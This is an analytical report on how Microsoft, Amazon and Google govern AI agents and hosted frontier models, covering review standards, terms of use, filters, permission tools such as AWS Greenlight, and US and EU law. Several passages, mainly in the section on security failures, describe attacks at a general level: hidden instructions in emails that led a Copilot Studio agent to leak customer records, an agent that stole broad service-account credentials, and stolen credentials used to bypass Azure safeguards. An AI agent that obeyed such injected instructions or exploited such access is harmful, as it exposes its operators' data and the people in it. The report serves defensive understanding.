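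Google's cloud business has described two kinds of review under the original principles, one of its AI products during development and one of early deals to do custom work for a customer. These reviews could stop a project. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google Cloud had turned down a financial firm that wanted help using AI to decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared the system would repeat existing racial and gender biases. As with Microsoft's reviews of custom systems, Google reviewed this project because it would have done some of the building itself. A lender that built a similar agent alone on Google's platform would not have needed the reviewers' agreement. Google has since reorganised its AI governance, so these descriptions may not match how it now reviews the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

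Google's Secure AI Framework, published in 2023, is easily confused with its Frontier Safety Framework. The Secure AI Framework deals with attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, corrupting its training data, or hiding instructions in its inputs. Google presents it as both a description of its own practice and advice for other organisations. One of its six elements calls for consistent security controls across platforms, and another calls for assessing an AI system's risks in the business process where it will operate.

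In 2025 Google extended the framework to agents with three principles: an agent should have a clearly identified human controller, its powers should be limited, and people should be able to observe what it plans and does. The freight company could apply all three by naming an employee responsible for the invoice agent, denying it access to payroll, and logging each payment it tries to cancel. These are sensible precautions against an agent that someone has tricked, but they would not help Google decide whether the underlying model could provide dangerous information about pathogens, and Google does not offer them for that purpose.

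### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. To get a certificate, an organisation has an independent auditor examine its management system: its policies, how it assigns responsibility, how it assesses the risks and effects of its AI, what records it keeps, and whether senior managers review the results. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between.

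An auditor visiting the Foundry team would want evidence that the team assesses new features and follows up on the problems it finds, but would not try to get a model on Foundry to plan a cyberattack. A company could therefore deserve its certificate for a well-documented process that still allows a risky product. Certification does give customers some outside assurance that the company follows its internal process.

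Microsoft lists Foundry and Copilot Studio among nine certified products, which it now audits under one shared process. Amazon announced its certification in November 2024, and Bedrock was one of the first four services included. Google Cloud also has a certificate, and its scope included the agent platform under its earlier name, Vertex AI. Companies add and rename services faster than auditors reissue certificates. AgentCore, for example, did not exist when Bedrock was first certified. A builder who needs certification for a contract should therefore check whether the current scope names the exact service.

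A certificate for a platform does not certify the models on it. The standard includes controls on relationships with suppliers and customers, which an auditor could use to ask how a host chooses model developers and divides responsibilities with them. But a company can leave out a control if it gives a justification, and no control sets a level of dangerous capability at which a host must remove a model.

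### How the standards treat severe risks

The three companies' general programmes add little of their own on weapons or major cyberattacks. Microsoft's Standard comes closest, because it sets additional requirements for certain scenarios, including frontier models. Microsoft says these requirements lead its teams to the same expectations as the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a team that follows the Standard should end up applying the framework's capability thresholds and its rules on pausing. The Standard does not appear to set thresholds for a wider group of models than the framework does.

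The rules for Sensitive Uses don't clearly fill the gap, although one of the criteria is significant physical injury and Microsoft considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Read literally, the rules could cover almost any general-purpose agent platform, because someone might use it to plan a violent crime. But Microsoft's own example is a workplace safety alert system, which suggests that it has more specific products in mind. The review also differs from the framework, which requires Microsoft to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Reviewers instead examine a product and decide what conditions it needs.

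Microsoft's rules on cyber risk may extend a little further. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says Microsoft applies some of its most rigorous measures to "AI systems with the most significant cyber capabilities". A system can combine several models with tools. Microsoft Defender, for instance, includes a set of agents that uses multiple models to search for vulnerabilities. If the agents together were much better at hacking than any single model they use, a rule about systems could catch a danger that testing each model would miss. Microsoft hasn't said how capable a system must be for the rule to apply, or whether the measures include refusing to release it. The rule would also have to fit within the Standard, so it probably would not apply to a hacking agent that a customer assembled on Foundry.

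After release, the general programmes can still bring severe risks to a company's attention. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were among the most frequent subjects. Microsoft says it has used such cases to tune its filters. This process is valuable, but it depends on somebody noticing and reporting a problem.

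| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | Responsible AI Standard | Eight dimensions; company-wide security and safety review | AI Principles; Secure AI Framework |
| What triggers a review | A generative AI release; more scrutiny for Sensitive Uses | Any software or AI project | Cloud products and some custom deals, in Google's older accounts |
| Customer's own agent | Not reviewed, unless Microsoft builds it | No published review | No published review, unless Google does custom work |
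| Power to stop a launch | Restricted uses cannot proceed; no published veto-holder for other cases | Implied by the mandatory review; criteria unpublished | Reviewers have rejected a custom project; current process unclear |
| Public detail | Structure, case studies and review counts | Dimensions; Service Cards for Amazon's models | Principles and security guidance |
| Severe-risk thresholds | Taken from the frontier framework | Only in the frontier framework | Only in the frontier framework |

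The general standards are probably more useful for the invoice agent than the frontier frameworks, because they deal with the harm it is most likely to cause. The agent is less likely to cancel valid payments unnoticed if a Foundry team has tested for planted memories or the platform logs every action. If the security staff build their network-scanning agent on a hosted open-weight model whose developer has no framework, the platform's standard may ensure that the agent has an identity, limited permissions and a log. But none of the three standards clearly requires the host to test how good the model is at hacking, or to remove it if it is alarmingly good.

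## Platform controls and terms of use that apply to a builder

A builder accepts the host's terms of use and works with the platform's technical controls whether or not a frontier framework covers the underlying model. The terms cover third-party models as well as first-party ones, so they apply to many agents that the frameworks leave out. The technical controls vary more, with some always on, some on by default, and many inactive until the builder sets them up.

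### What the terms forbid

Microsoft's main rules for builders are in its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. AWS has a general Acceptable Use Policy and a Responsible AI Policy. Google has a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy in addition to its ordinary cloud terms.

All three companies address weapons mostly through broad rules against illegal activity, violence and terrorism, whereas a frontier framework would name chemical or biological weapons. AWS also forbids customers to use its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control, but this rule does not prohibit their use in a weapon that a person controls.

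The rules on cyberattacks are more direct. Microsoft prohibits support for active attacks, such as delivering malware or running the servers that control it. AWS forbids customers from violating the security of any network or device, and Google forbids malware, phishing and disruption of other people's systems. The freight company's IT department can therefore use an agent to scan its own network. Scanning a carrier's network without permission would probably breach the terms of whichever platform it used, even if the agent found nothing.

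All three companies also restrict unsupervised decisions about people. Microsoft requires appropriate human oversight when an application could injure someone or seriously affect their legal or financial position, job prospects or human rights. AWS requires customers to assess the risks of "consequential decisions", such as those on lending or hiring, and to add suitable oversight and testing. Google prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields, including finance and employment.

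An agent that disputes invoices from large haulage firms probably falls outside these rules, because the rules protect individuals. But some carriers are self-employed drivers, and a cancelled payment could leave one of them unable to pay the rent. The freight company should have a person approve any cancellation of a payment to these drivers. It has to decide for itself how careful that approval must be, since even a clerk who clicks through hundreds of cancellations an hour is arguably supervising the agent.

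### How hosts find breaches

Hosts look for misuse mainly by running automated checks on the traffic to and from a model. On Bedrock, the amount of traffic AWS keeps for these checks depends on the model's developer. For example, the rules for Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra differ. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on Azure describes classifiers that look for harmful content and for patterns of abuse over time. Microsoft may store suspicious material for up to 30 days for review, though approved customers can get an exemption. Google also uses automated detection and, for some customers, logs suspicious prompts for its staff to examine.

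These checks detect forbidden content better than they detect missing supervision. A request to cancel a payment looks the same to the host whether or not somebody at the freight company reads it first. AWS can ask customers about their intended uses under its policy, but presumably it asks mostly when it already has reason to be suspicious.

In one known case, in which the account holders were victims, Microsoft sued a group in December 2024 for using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service, bypass its safeguards and sell access to people who made abusive images. Microsoft had discovered the activity that July. The case is evidence that a host can detect and pursue organised misuse, but it concerned images. A patient attacker seeking technical help with a weapon might be much harder to detect.

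### Content filters on other firms' models

Microsoft Foundry filters prompts and answers by default for OpenAI's models and for many others that it runs as a managed service. The filters screen for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempts to override the model's instructions. But when Claude arrived on Foundry in November 2025, Microsoft told customers that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude at deployment and that they should configure their own. A builder who switched from GPT to Claude would therefore have lost Microsoft's default filters, though Claude still had Anthropic's training and safeguards.

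Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, works with models from any developer, but the customer has to create a guardrail and apply it. Amazon's own Nova models have separate filters. Google's Gemini models have a few filters that customers can't turn off, including one for child sexual abuse material. They also have adjustable filters, which are off by default for recent versions. Google also sells Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers for any model once a customer sets it up.

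The freight company could add such a filter to catch instructions hidden in an invoice. The general categories are less suited to severe risks, because a question about growing a pathogen may contain no hateful, sexual or violent language. A builder can add forbidden topics, but a builder who wants to grow a pathogen would not forbid that topic.

### Identities, permissions and logs

If the invoice agent signs in as a payments clerk, it can do everything the clerk can, and its mistakes will appear under the clerk's name in the payment system's records. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes AWS's IAM for Agents as a replacement for this borrowed access that gives an agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. Each sub-agent, a helper to which the main agent delegates part of a task, also gets an identity, according to ITPro. The freight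 company could then let one sub-agent read invoices and reserve cancellations for another.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported in December 2026 that these identities were still in preview, which lets customers try them before general release. The site earns money from affiliate links, so a builder should confirm the preview status with AWS.

Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID, which gives identities to agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry. Agents on Google's platform can also sign in with their own identities.

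An identity is useful only with sensible permissions and good records. All three clouds automatically record administrative changes, such as edits to an agent's settings, but they are less consistent about recording what the agent does. Bedrock doesn't log prompts and answers in the customer's account unless the customer turns logging on, Foundry's detailed traces need a connected monitoring service, and Google leaves most data access logs off by default. The freight company should turn on these logs and traces before it launches the agent, because it can't create them afterward for actions that weren't recorded.

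| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Terms of use; logs of administrative changes | Terms of use; automated abuse detection on Bedrock; logs of administrative changes | Terms of use; a few fixed Gemini filters; logs of administrative changes |
| On by default | Filters for OpenAI's and many other models; abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models | Amazon's filters for Nova | Automated abuse monitoring for Gemini |
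| Builder must choose | Filters for Claude; limits on connectors; detailed traces | Bedrock Guardrails; rules on tool use; logs of prompts and answers | Adjustable Gemini filters; Model Armor; most logs of data access |

### How AWS Greenlight checks an agent's actions

A builder can write "never cancel a payment without checking the delivery record" in an agent's instructions, but the model may fail to apply the rule, or a hidden instruction may override it. AWS Greenlight, announced in preview on 1 December 2026, puts such rules outside the model. It uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts.

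Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) and Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* describe the process. For the invoice agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination. The freight company allows the ones the agent needs, such as the invoice archive and the payment system.
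2. The company writes rules in plain language or selects documents, such as its payment procedures, from which a language model drafts them. Greenlight can also suggest rules based on the agent's past behaviour.
3. Greenlight translates each rule into a mathematical form. "Check the delivery record before cancelling, and get approval above $1,000" might become: allow *cancel* only if *checked* is true and either *amount* ≤ 1,000 or *approved* is true.
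4. Automated reasoning searches for conflicts between rules and for sequences of actions that would break one. If it finds such a sequence, it displays it as a counterexample.
5. The company sees which scenarios and recorded tool calls a proposed rule would block, and then approves or changes the rule.
6. Greenlight installs the approved rules in AgentCore Gateway, through which the agent's tool calls pass, or in Strands Box, an open-source enclosure for running agents. Each call is then subject to the rules before it takes effect.
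7. The company can later supply records of the agent's activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for approval.

The fourth step can find problems that are hard to see when checking one permission at a time. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight checks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. Suppose the invoice agent can correct delivery records and cancel payments that don't match them. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent alter a record and then cancel a valid payment because it no longer matches.

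A builder who doesn't want to rely on a preview can use an older AWS product, Policy in AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March. The product converts rules written in plain language into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions, and the gateway checks each request against them. One example from Amazon blocks refunds above $1,000. Another, from AWS, lets an agent draft messages to donors but not send one to more than 100 recipients. The service checks that rule against the tool's list of inputs to make sure the limit applies to a real field in the request.

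AWS has since added temporal policies, which also depend on what the agent did earlier and are written in Dogwood, a language that builds on Cedar. These policies can reduce an agent's permissions when a person is no longer involved, and they record the reason for each decision, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that Dogwood rules can also call Bedrock Guardrails to check free text. This is useful for an email to a carrier, where the danger may be in the wording and a numerical limit wouldn't help.

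### What the mathematical proof covers

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, argues that even very reliable agents fail too often over long tasks. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he says that a 0.1 per cent error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35 per cent chance of success. The figure is nearly 37 per cent (0.999^1000) if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, so this is only a rough illustration, but it is a good reason to put firm limits on actions that a company can't reverse.

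Garman goes too far when he says that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". A proof can establish that a formal rule holds in every case the model of the system includes, but not that a language model drafted the rule the company meant or that the company's procedure was sensible. Le Goff uses refunds as an example in *AWS Greenlight veut empêcher un agent IA d'agir avant les vérifications obligatoires*, noting that if the procedure omits an important condition, Greenlight does not supply it.

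In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's claim that companies will need to test each rule only once. That seems too optimistic for an agent whose tools change. If a new version of the payment system lets the agent reduce a payment to one cent, the agent may still follow a rule about cancellations while paying the driver almost nothing.

An AWS representative was more cautious in an interview with Computertrends. He called Greenlight "just one tool in the toolbox" and said AWS shares responsibility for agent safety with its customers. He declined to estimate how long a company would need to turn its policies into rules. Legal and finance teams may want incompatible things, and while Greenlight can reveal the conflict, people have to settle it.

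Temporal policies govern only traffic that goes through AgentCore Gateway, and they evaluate events within a session, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If a developer connected the invoice agent directly to the payment system, the policies would not apply to its cancellations. A series of small cancellations in separate sessions might also exceed a limit on their total without being blocked.

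Delta Air Lines helped AWS develop Greenlight and plans to use it, but Delta's agents still work under human supervision. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that Delta also built its own switch that cuts off an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Greenlight has been public for only a few days, so there is no independent evidence yet of how well it works in ordinary use.

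### The nearest Microsoft and Google equivalents

In Copilot Studio, administrators can use data policies to block particular connectors or stop an agent from combining connectors from different groups. The freight company could use these policies to prevent an agent from using both the payment system and a public file-sharing service. Like Greenlight's rules, the policies are firm and operate outside the model, but they are coarser because they mostly govern which connections an agent has rather than the order or circumstances of its actions.

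Copilot Studio can also send an agent's planned tool call to Microsoft Defender or another security product, which decides whether to allow it. When Microsoft introduced this in 2025, the agent waited up to one second for an answer and went ahead if none came. The short wait keeps agents fast, but a dangerous call would go through if the security product responded too slowly. AWS's gateway policies, by contrast, deny calls by default.

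Google's closest equivalent is its gateway, which is in limited preview and lets customers apply access rules to agents. Developers who use Google's Agent Development Kit can also write a check that runs before each tool call and can block it. This check runs outside the model but usually inside the agent's own program, so it offers less protection if someone takes over that program. Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to offer anything like Greenlight's mathematical search for conflicts before an agent goes live.

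### Two documented security failures

In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on a customer-service agent it had built in Copilot Studio and modelled on one Microsoft had publicised. The researchers sent the agent emails containing hidden instructions, and it disclosed details of its tools and then records from a customer database, without any employee having to click on anything. Microsoft blocked the attack after Zenity reported it, but Zenity argued that filters for known malicious prompts would not stop differently worded ones. A rule limiting the agent to the records of the customer who wrote to it would have been more dependable.

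In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described a different weakness in Google's agent platform, then called Vertex AI. By default, an agent ran under a Google-managed account with broad permissions. The researchers built a malicious agent that obtained the account's credentials and used them to read stored data elsewhere in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation to explain how the platform uses these accounts and recommended that customers use their own accounts, with only the permissions an agent needs.

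The freight company could have had the second problem without making any obvious mistake, because it would have inherited permissions it never chose to grant. Neither discovery would clearly have required a new assessment under the three frontier frameworks.

### Permission limits and framework commitments

Some of these controls resemble commitments in the frameworks, but most of them answer a different question.

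| Control | What it does | Nearest framework commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Prohibit certain uses of any model on the platform | Restricting deployment of a dangerous model | The host need not measure what the model can do |
| Content filters | Block some prompts and answers | Safeguards for a model above a threshold | Builders can often weaken or omit them |
| Abuse detection | Looks for misuse by customers | Monitoring after release | A finding may lead to a suspended account without a new test of the model |
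| Identity and logs | Establish which agent did what | Monitoring after release | The records mainly help the agent's owner |
| Permissions and Greenlight | Limit one agent's actions | No close equivalent | The builder sets the limits |

AWS comes closest to a frontier framework's structure in design guidance on its Architecture Blog, which describes a system that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score and safety a fifth. The system expands an agent's freedom slowly but can remove it immediately, and a single unauthorised tool call in adversarial tests blocks the agent's release. Like a frontier framework, this has a test, a threshold and a decision to withhold something. But the tests check whether the agent exceeds permissions the builder sets, and the builder decides whether to follow the guidance.

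This works well when the builder is the one who needs protection. The freight company doesn't want its agent to cancel valid payments, so it has good reason to write a strict rule and keep the logs. A criminal who built a hacking agent on the same platform could choose not to use Greenlight, or could write a rule that let the agent scan any network it could reach, and Greenlight would then allow those scans.

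Limits on an agent's permissions can still hinder a malicious builder if the host imposes them, for example by refusing to connect the agent to certain networks. Otherwise, the platform relies mainly on filters the builder can't remove, the model's refusals and the chance that abuse detection will flag the traffic. Knowing whether these are enough requires testing how much the model could help an attacker who gets past them.

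## What the law requires of a company that hosts frontier models

None of the main laws on frontier AI clearly requires a company to test a model for severe risks merely for hosting it. California, New York and Illinois place that duty on the firm that trained the model, and the European Union places it on the model's "provider", which is usually the same firm. A host can have lesser duties, particularly in Europe, where a company that supplies tools for certain sensitive systems must share information with the builder. Some of the American laws are also loosely worded, which makes it unclear how they apply to hosts that train large models themselves.

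### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

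Large frontier developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google easily pass the revenue test, so their duties under SB 53 depend on what each has trained. A cloud company that had never trained a model this large would have no duties under the law, even if it hosted frontier models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, but this duty would not have covered the sale of access to finished models.

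The compute threshold may also exclude models that a company advertises as frontier models. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^14 tokens.

Developers of other large open-weight models reported using roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2025. Training Ergo on 40 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The total could be higher because it also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Even so, Ergo may well fall outside SB 53.

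The law is harder to apply to a host that is also a frontier developer, as Google very probably is because of Gemini. Under SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. This definition closely fits what Google does with Claude in Model Garden. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and the clause doesn't say the developer must have trained the model. Read literally, the clause could require Google to publish a report when it adds a new Claude model that exceeds the compute threshold.

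The legislature probably did not intend to make Google publish a transparency report for Claude. The required framework applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and a developer must report serious incidents involving "its" frontier models. A large developer's transparency report must also summarise the assessments it made under its framework, and Google would have no such assessments for Claude. A model that Anthropic has already released is also arguably no longer new. Even on the literal reading, Google could copy most of the basic information, such as the model's release date and intended uses, from Anthropic's documentation, and it would not have to test Claude.

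A host might also become a frontier developer by retraining another firm's model, because the 10^26-operation threshold counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. In California, it probably would not if it did only a small share of the training. If Microsoft spent 2 × 10^24 operations fine-tuning a model that had taken 1.2 × 10^26 to train, the result would be a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", and Microsoft would have used less than 2 per cent of the total. New York uses the same phrase, but Illinois leaves it out, so its definition is less clear.

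The legislature evidently considered agents, since the law's catastrophic risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a theft "with no meaningful human oversight". The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. These clauses affect which risks a developer must manage, but they impose no duties on the company that supplied the agent's tools. The freight company's invoice agent would also have to cause an extraordinary loss to reach the $1 billion threshold.

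California may change these definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by January 2027, so The National Law Review expects the law's scope to evolve. But the department can only recommend changes, and the definitions it must review concern frontier models and their developers, not hosts.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A 2026 amendment replaced the law's compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendment became law, concluded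 that the Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

New York also prohibits a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A host that is itself a large frontier developer must file because of its own models, but the bill does not require a separate statement for each model it hosts.

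The penalty clause is more loosely worded. It applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure "as required by this section". A host deploys and operates models in the ordinary sense of those words, so the regulator could try to apply the clause to a cloud company that offered a model whose developer had never filed a disclosure. That might happen with a very large open-weight model from a foreign developer.

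The host would have a good defence, because the section requires only large frontier developers to file. The bill does not define a "large frontier model", which suggests careless drafting more than a plan to regulate hosts. The fine would be $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs, which is unlikely to change how AWS runs its catalogue. The regulator could clarify the clause using its power to make rules implementing the Act.

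Another clause lets a large frontier developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a safety incident. If an agent on Foundry caused such harm, the model's developer could blame Microsoft's controls or the builder's permissions. This gives a host another reason to keep good records, although the clause doesn't make Microsoft or the builder liable.

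The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The disclosure requirement starts in January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, has the same thresholds and "any person" penalty as the other two states' laws.

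The audits could help settle what the frameworks cover. Every year, a large frontier developer will have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework section, including the requirement to follow its own framework. To audit Microsoft, an auditor would presumably have to decide what "any model" means. The auditor would have access to unredacted documents, and Microsoft would have to publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor would have no duty to test Claude or any other hosted model.

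Hosting can also make a developer subject to these laws. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets all three as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A foreign developer with no American office could therefore take on legal duties when a cloud company offers its model to customers in Chicago, though a state might struggle to enforce them. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold now, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

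### Who provides a model under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the AI systems that people build with them. A model's provider is the firm that develops it, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has some duties on documentation and copyright, with exceptions for some open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If Amazon trained Ergo on 40 trillion tokens, it would be above the European threshold but below California's.

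Anthropic therefore remains the provider of Claude when a European customer uses it through Bedrock. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a similar example, in which a developer uploads a model to another firm's online repository and is still the provider. The Act also places duties on distributors, but its definition covers those who supply AI systems and does not mention models, so listing Claude in a catalogue does not make Amazon its distributor under the Act.

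A host would become the provider if it commissioned a model from another developer and sold it under its own name. It can also become the provider by modifying a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Microsoft adopted the same fraction in its framework. The modifier then generally has to document only its changes, such as new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure is an indicative test that courts could reject. Connecting a database to Claude involves no training, so it would not make the freight company the provider of Claude.

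Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model, a firm that builds the model into a system and places that system on the EU market becomes the model's provider. A cloud company could become a provider this way if it used an open-weight model with such a licence in its own agent product.

### The Code of Practice and the systems around a model

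The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, though the Act still applies to its models.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. But signatories accept that, when assessing a model, they should consider the software around it and the computing power available to run it, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. They should test the model with tools and scaffolding like those in its expected use. They may also have to update the model's risk report if it gains access to new tools or the systems that use it change materially.

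The Code goes further here than any of the three companies' frameworks. For example, if Amazon gave Nova much more powerful tools through AgentCore, the Code could require Amazon to reconsider its assessment of Nova. Amazon would also struggle to argue that common agent tools were unforeseeable, since it can see which ones sell. It could more easily argue that it didn't foresee a single builder's vulnerability scanner, because it may not know about it.

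By signing the Code, Amazon took on these duties for its own models. For Claude on Bedrock, the duties fall to Anthropic, which sees less than Amazon does of the agents that Amazon's customers build. The Code therefore relies on developers and hosts cooperating, but it does not require Amazon to assess Claude.

### When an agent or its tools create a duty in Europe

Under the Act's rules on AI systems, the freight company could be both the provider and the deployer of its agent. It would be the provider if it builds the agent and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use, and the deployer because it uses the agent in its business. The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, judging individuals' creditworthiness and managing workers.

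An agent that checks invoices from large haulage firms probably isn't on the list, but it might be if the company also used it to rate self-employed drivers and decide which to keep hiring. As provider, the company would then have to manage the agent's risks, write technical documentation and design the agent so that people could oversee it. As deployer, it would have to assign competent staff to supervise the agent and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

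These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028.

This part of the Act also gives the host its clearest duty. A firm that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If the freight company built its driver-rating agent with AgentCore, AWS would have to make such an agreement with the company.

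A platform such as Copilot Studio might count as a general-purpose AI system, because builders can use it for many purposes. A builder who turned it into a high-risk system would become that system's provider, and Microsoft would have to cooperate with the builder unless it had clearly ruled out such a change, which a host could do in its terms of use. A host that sold another firm's finished agent in an online marketplace would have more duties, because it would be distributing an AI system. If the agent were high-risk, the host would have to check that it had the required conformity marking and instructions.

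These rules help a driver whose work depends on an agent, but they do little about severe misuse. The Act classifies systems mainly by intended use, so the freight company's network-scanning agent would probably not count as high-risk, however good its model was at hacking. The duty to cooperate requires giving the builder information but does not require testing the model.

### The White House accord

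On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord is voluntary. It does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board. The controls should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", which is relevant to agents.

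The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, though the outlet is partisan. The quoted passages address "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" and describe each company as responsible for "its own technology". They do not mention hosting, cloud platforms or other firms' models. Google's signature therefore appears to cover Gemini but not the Claude models that Google hosts, which Anthropic's signature covers. On Bedrock, OpenAI's commitment under the accord covers GPT-6 Astra, but Amazon has made no such commitment for Ergo.

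| Rules | Who must assess a model for severe risks | A company that only hosts the model | A company that supplies agent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Large frontier developer | No duty | No duty |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | No clear duty, but a loosely worded penalty | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developer | No clear duty, but a loosely worded penalty | No duty |
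| EU rules on models, in force | Provider of a model with systemic risk | No duty, unless it becomes the provider | No duty |
| EU rules on high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Not a test for severe misuse; the provider manages the system's risks | May have to supply information | Written agreement with the system's provider |
| White House accord, voluntary | Each signatory, for its own models | Not mentioned in the quoted passages | Not mentioned in the quoted passages |

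### How the laws shape the frameworks

Microsoft describes its 2026 framework as an update following the EU Code and the laws in New York and California. Their influence extends beyond the one-third rule. The update added two risk domains, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are among the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. The previous version already covered the other two, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

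These laws also help to interpret Microsoft's promise to screen "any model" that frontier laws cover. Some of them cover Claude, so the promise could include it. But the laws require Anthropic to test Claude. If Microsoft meant to align its framework with them, it had no reason to take on that duty as well. This supports the reading that the framework excludes models that Microsoft only hosts.

Aligning the framework with the Act probably extended it to more of Microsoft's own models. The 2025 edition set a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would not automatically have needed screening. If Microsoft places that model on the European market now, the Act's lower threshold brings it into scope.

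Google's framework borrows the phrase "high-impact capabilities" from the AI Act, but its glossary compares a model with other Google models, whereas the Act compares it with the most advanced models from any developer. Amazon's framework predates the Code and the enactment of all three state laws, so its limit to models "developed by Amazon" can't be a response to them. If Amazon is a large frontier developer, SB 53 requires it to review its framework every year but to publish only material changes.

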